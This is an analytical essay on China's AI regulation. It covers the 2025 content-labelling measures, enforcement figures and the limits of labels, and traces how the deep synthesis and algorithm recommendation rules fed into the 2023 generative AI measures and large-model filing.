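Yu published the regulator's own figures in February 2026. In four months, the chatbots Doubao, DeepSeek, Qianwen and Wenxin and other major generation services had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content. Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu, Weibo and other distribution platforms had added prominent notices to more than 220 million. These preliminary counts show that large companies built the system quickly. Yu doesn't estimate how much synthetic content went unlabelled, so the counts can't be used to calculate a compliance rate. People never publish most of what a chatbot writes for them, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't measure evasion either.

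Yu also cites a survey by the secretariat of the national committee for cybersecurity standards, the body that issued practical guidance on labelling. A month after the measures took effect, 76.4% of respondents had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels helped them recognise synthetic content. The survey did not test whether people could tell real content from fake. Yu claims that labelling has narrowed the space for false information, but gives no measurement. Yu acknowledges that work remains, and wants platforms to move from "basic implementation" to full and standardised compliance.

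*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in the European Union, notes that there is little systematic, independent evidence on how social media platforms apply AI labels.

Most of the enforcement totals cover more than labelling. A national campaign against AI misuse began in April 2026. In its first phase regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, according to *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. By September the second phase had led to the removal of 5.61 million pieces of content and action against 49,000 accounts. The targets included false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), and much of this would be illegal even if it were labelled.

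According to a headline from the Hong Kong agency, a drive against false content without AI labels involved 13,421 accounts in total. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the CAC sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations. Mills writes for a minor news site, so the claim needs confirmation from an official notice. If the report is correct, the CAC has enforced the labelling duty against the makers of generation tools as well as the people who post with them.

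### How well labels work

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels, points out that a screenshot removes the metadata used by C2PA, an international standard for recording where content came from, and that platforms which don't support the standard may strip it. China's metadata labels have the same weakness. Visible labels partly make up for this because they survive a screenshot unless someone crops or covers them, and platforms also search for other traces. The national standard also reserves space in the metadata for security information that could reveal tampering, but this gives no protection until companies use it.

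Better technology would help only partly. Li Wenlong (2026), a law professor at Zhejiang University, lists four ways to authenticate AI content, all with drawbacks: detecting patterns in it, matching it against stored records, attaching metadata and embedding watermarks. Regulators mostly combine the last two. Of these methods, China requires only metadata, so its system is cheaper to adopt but easier to defeat than one with mandatory watermarks.

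A more serious difficulty is that the people who do the most harm have no reason to cooperate. A fraudster can run a downloaded model on a private computer, where no service provider adds a label, and post the result without declaring it. Wide use of labels could help the fraudster if viewers assume that anything unlabelled is real. Detection may also come too late. The head of content safety at a news platform, quoted in an article carried by East View Press, said AI-generated images and videos may go unflagged for hours.

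Defenders can reply that labels are part of a larger system, in which identity checks and logs help the police find people who lie. A case from March 2025 supports them. A man named Xu used an app's AI writing feature to invent a story about a celebrity's gambling losses in Macau. The police announced their findings within four days, and Xu received eight days' detention. The new measures were published that month but did not take effect until September, so they played no part in the case.

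Labels are more useful to people who have no wish to deceive. After the earthquake in Shigatse, Tibet, in January 2025, an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble circulated widely. Many who shared it probably believed it, and a label attached when the picture was made could have warned them. The same user study notes that a label shows how an image was made but not why, so it can expose an honest mistake as well as a deliberate fake. Warning people who would share a fake in good faith seems to me the best reason for compulsory labelling, but it depends on the person who makes the image using a service that complies.

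Regulators also have to decide how much AI editing makes content synthetic. The deep synthesis rule covers image enhancement but doesn't define a "significant" alteration. A portrait app might brighten a face, smooth the skin and then reshape the jaw, and the rule doesn't specify when the picture needs a visible label. European regulators face the same question. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) discusses recommendations that large platforms label synthetic or manipulated images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic. Like Article 17, this approach is based on the effect on viewers rather than the amount of editing. That test is sensible for a person reviewing a single video, but it is hard to automate for millions of them.

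A "suspected" label on a genuine photograph can also damage the photographer's credibility. A Chinese legal critique, *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, finds that the 2025 measures lack remedies, assign overlapping duties and set uneven standards for fulfilling them. It calls for clear principles on wrong labels and for exceptions as technology changes. The complaint is fair, although the deep synthesis rule does require deep synthesis providers to handle appeals. Foreign platforms are often no better. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when the platform mislabels human-made work as AI-generated.

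## Whether the two rules laid the groundwork for generative AI regulation

The Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, pictures, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The two earlier rules could be called groundwork for these measures because the measures cite them, reuse their procedures, or continue the habit of regulating one application at a time, or because the drafters planned the whole sequence. The citations and shared procedures are easy to confirm. The measures also share the earlier rules' approach, but this is weaker evidence that those rules laid the groundwork. There is little sign that anyone was planning the measures before ChatGPT appeared.

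### From ChatGPT to the generative AI measures

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days after the date on the deep synthesis rule. That rule already covered chatbots, because its definition includes question-and-answer dialogue among the techniques for generating text. The January 2022 draft, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), included it too. Lawyers could therefore advise on ChatGPT without waiting for new legislation. In February 2023, Lu Zaiguang and colleagues at Han Kun analysed ChatGPT under China's existing algorithm rules, especially those on generation and synthesis, in *探析生成式 AI 系列（一）*.

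Regulators still wanted a new rule. According to Sheehan, the deep synthesis rule technically covered tools like ChatGPT, but regulators had not anticipated how powerful or popular such tools would be. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It adopted the text on 23 May, six weeks after the draft, compared with nine months for the deep synthesis rule. Six other agencies then agreed to the measures, and the order is dated 10 July.

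Meanwhile, the deep synthesis rule was already affecting the market. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator announced it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), by Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan, also of Han Kun, quotes the operator's notice to developers without naming the operator. In the notice, the operator said the apps lacked the licences they needed to operate in China, including one from the industry ministry, and told developers to seek professional advice on complying with the deep synthesis rule.

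The generative AI measures were public by then but would not take effect for another two weeks, so the store relied on the rule already in force. That rule requires app stores to check providers' security assessments and filings. It doesn't create an industry ministry licence, so the store presumably had the general telecommunications rules in mind. The notice shows how one company understood its obligations under government pressure, but it isn't evidence that a regulator ordered the removals.

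### What the measures take from the earlier rules

The measures refer to both rules. Article 17 requires generative AI services with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability to file their algorithms under the algorithm recommendation rule. Article 12 requires providers to label pictures, videos and other generated content under the deep synthesis rule. Neither article sets out its own procedure, so without the earlier rules the drafters would have had to write one.

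The opening article of the generative AI measures, by contrast, does not cite either rule as a legal basis. Like the earlier rules, it cites the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, but it replaces their fourth authority, a State Council regulation on internet services, with the Science and Technology Progress Law. The drafters kept the earlier regulatory mechanisms but made the aim of developing the technology more explicit.

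The filing system had already brought the two rules together, and it provided a working way to register generative AI before the measures existed. Sheehan notes that the CAC added a separate process for technical supporters when it finished the deep synthesis rule. The online form merged the two rules' categories into a single option, "generation and synthesis (deep synthesis)". Xie and Zhao think this settled any argument over whether the terms meant different things. In June 2023 the CAC published its first list of deep synthesis filings, of 41 algorithms, most of which produced text, speech or images.

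### A chatbot opened in August 2023

In late August 2023 eight companies and institutions, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, opened their large models to the Chinese public, as Asian Legal Business reported. They were the first to complete large-model filing, the review that a generative AI service passes before launch. A company that opened a general-purpose chatbot alongside them would have had these main duties:

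| Duty | Source |
|---|---|
| Verify users' identities before letting them publish | Deep synthesis rule, Article 9 |
| Screen prompts and answers | Deep synthesis rule, Article 10 |
| Label generated content | Deep synthesis rule, Articles 16 and 17; Article 12 of the measures |
| File the algorithm | Algorithm recommendation rule, Article 24; Article 17 of the measures |
| Carry out a security assessment | Regulations from 2017 and 2018; Article 17 of the measures |
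| Use lawfully sourced training data and work to improve its quality | The measures, Article 7 |
| Give clear instructions to the people who annotate training data | The measures, Article 8 |
| Correct the model, for example by retraining it, after it produces illegal content | The measures, Article 14 |
| Pass large-model filing before launch | Regulators' practice; no article names it |

The older rules mainly govern how a company deals with its users and what it does with its chatbot's answers, while most of the new duties concern how it builds the model. The deep synthesis rule did already cover the security of training data, but it didn't require providers to improve the data's accuracy or diversity.

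The same duties can apply to a company that has never trained a model. Xie and Zhao explain that a firm that builds its chatbot on another company's model, through a programming interface, may count as a provider. A test version may count as a public service if enough people use it. A company that sells only to businesses may also be covered, because a customer might use the chatbot to answer questions from the public. The supplier of the underlying model may also have to file, as a technical supporter under the deep synthesis rule. The lawyers found that algorithm filing usually took two to three months, longer than the official 30 working days, because companies often had to correct their materials.

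### What changed between April and July 2023

The April draft was much stricter than the final measures, as a side-by-side comparison by Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun shows:

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public | Services to the public; research and internal use exempt |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
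| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model; no deadline |
| Penalties in the text itself | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination of the service | Warnings and orders to correct; suspension in serious cases |

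No developer could have met the draft's standard for generated content, since language models make factual errors that developers can't reliably prevent. The final wording calls for effort instead of a guaranteed result. 段 and colleagues say that the narrower scope greatly reduced the burden on companies developing models and reassured firms that wanted to use generative AI in their own work. PwC's August 2023 analysis notes that the measures favour guidance and correction where existing law sets no penalty. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* describes the revisions similarly, although it presents control as the main purpose.

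The changes between the April draft and the final measures mostly relaxed the new requirements, though they are sometimes hard to reconcile with a steady build-up of regulation. The final text kept the draft's references to algorithm filing and to the deep synthesis rule's labels. It dropped a requirement that users give their real identities, but the deep synthesis rule still required an identity check for anyone who wanted to publish through the service. The measures set no fines, but a company that fails to file its algorithm can presumably still be fined under the algorithm recommendation rule. Companies that read only the new measures would therefore have underestimated their obligations.

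The seven signatories may help explain the softer tone. They included the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency), the Ministry of Education and the Ministry of Science and Technology, none of which had signed either earlier rule. All three have reasons to want the technology to succeed. The scholarly article *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* finds a tension in the measures between controlling risks, particularly from content, and encouraging innovation.

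### Large-model filing

The best argument against simple continuity with the two earlier rules is how regulators applied the generative AI measures. In practice, they moved towards the near-licensing that Sheehan describes, which began as informal exchanges with companies about whether their models were safe enough to release. They did so even though the final text seems to retreat from prior approval. The April draft required a provider to submit a security assessment to the CAC before offering its service, while the final text requires only an assessment under existing state rules.

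In October 2023 a Chinese standards body proposed specific tests. Under its draft, objectionable material had to make up less than 4% of each training dataset, and more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how often a model could refuse sensitive questions, so a company couldn't pass by having its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

The final national standard, available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, gives much more detail on good practice. For example, developers should have procedures to keep personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

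Accounts differ on how large-model filing relates to the older system. Sheehan treats it as a change in the algorithm registry itself. A guide from the law firm Haldanes (2024) describes two tracks, with a general filing for certain algorithms and a specific one for generative AI models. Timing may explain part of the difference, since regulators were still improvising in 2023 and the procedures were clearer a year later.

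If the algorithm registry became the approval process for generative AI, the algorithm recommendation rule contributed more than its drafters could have expected. But the approval process may owe at least as much to security assessments, which are older than both rules. Xie and Zhao trace these assessments to requirements that the industry ministry, the CAC and the police introduced from 2016 onwards. By August 2023, assessments of generative AI already examined a company's staff, internal rules, data security, account management and content checks, far more than the completeness check in ordinary algorithm filing. Large-model filing resembles these assessments more closely than it resembles the registry, despite the shared word "filing".

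### Whether the drafters planned the sequence

Sheehan gives the fullest account of how the rules built on one another, and argues that the algorithm recommendation and deep synthesis rules laid the foundations of China's AI regulation. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content. The committee chose recommendation algorithms and deepfakes as two of its three subjects, and brought together academics, think tanks and large platforms to work on them. At the end of that year the CAC issued two sets of content rules that covered the same subjects more crudely. In December 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee included both subjects in a five-year legislative programme. The algorithm recommendation and deep synthesis rules followed, along with the registry that regulators later used for generative AI.

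Sheehan also describes a deliberate method in which Chinese regulators often issue a rule quickly, see which parts work, and then correct or extend it with another. Some of the same people also stayed involved. Shi Lin, who had led the 2019 committee, went on to head a committee on AI safety and security that the same alliance founded in September 2023.

This is good evidence that regulators expected to keep revising their rules, but much weaker evidence that they had a generative AI rule in mind. The Central Committee's programme named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the deep synthesis rule already covered chatbots, so its drafters had little reason to plan a second rule for the same products. Different parts of the CAC also seem to have drafted the earlier rules and the generative AI one. Sheehan attributes the first two rules to its Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law and the generative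 AI draft to its Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau. This is an inference from which bureau received public comments, and bureaus consult one another, but this division of work doesn't suggest a single team working through a plan.

Sheehan's study starts from the finished rules and traces their parts backwards, which is a good way to find antecedents but can make a series of improvised decisions look more orderly than it was. Sheehan acknowledges this, describing the process as often ad hoc. The registry's antecedents, for example, go back well before the rules. The CAC had created a registry for blockchain services in 2019, other authorities had long kept registers of websites, and the legal scholar Liu Deliang had called for a register of algorithms in 2016. An expert whom the CAC consulted had also pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by its agencies.

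Commentary linking the two rules to generative AI counts as a forecast only if it was written before 30 November 2022. Later commentary, such as Sheehan's February 2024 study, interprets what had already happened. The same test would apply to anything by Zuo.

### Rules since 2023

Chinese regulators have continued to write rules for particular technologies. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes a framework of separate measures that lets regulators respond quickly as technologies emerge. This pattern is weak evidence that one rule led to another, because a regulator that works this way might well have written a separate rule for generative AI even if it had never regulated recommendation feeds.

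The labelling measures of 2025 are tied more explicitly to the two rules than the generative AI measures are. Their first article names the algorithm recommendation rule, the deep synthesis rule and the generative AI measures as part of their legal basis, and they apply to services covered by any of the three. The CAC used them to set out in detail a labelling duty that had developed across several texts.

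By 2026 the framework also included a rule on human-like interactive services, which Legal 500 calls "anthropomorphic AI services". The best-known examples are AI companions, which *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) describes as chatbots designed for personalised and emotionally intense interaction, with characters that users can customise in intimate detail. The generative AI measures would already apply to a companion offered to the Chinese public, because it generates text. Regulators still added a new rule, much as they had written new measures for chatbots that the deep synthesis rule already covered, but this time they moved from a broad technology to a narrower application.

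China still has no general AI law. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, and The China Project reported that a first draft was expected in late 2024. Legal scholars circulated their own draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, which lists Zhang and Yang first among its drafters. It would set out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse, and would allow developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases. According to the International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*, the basic laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information still provide the legal support for regulating AI.
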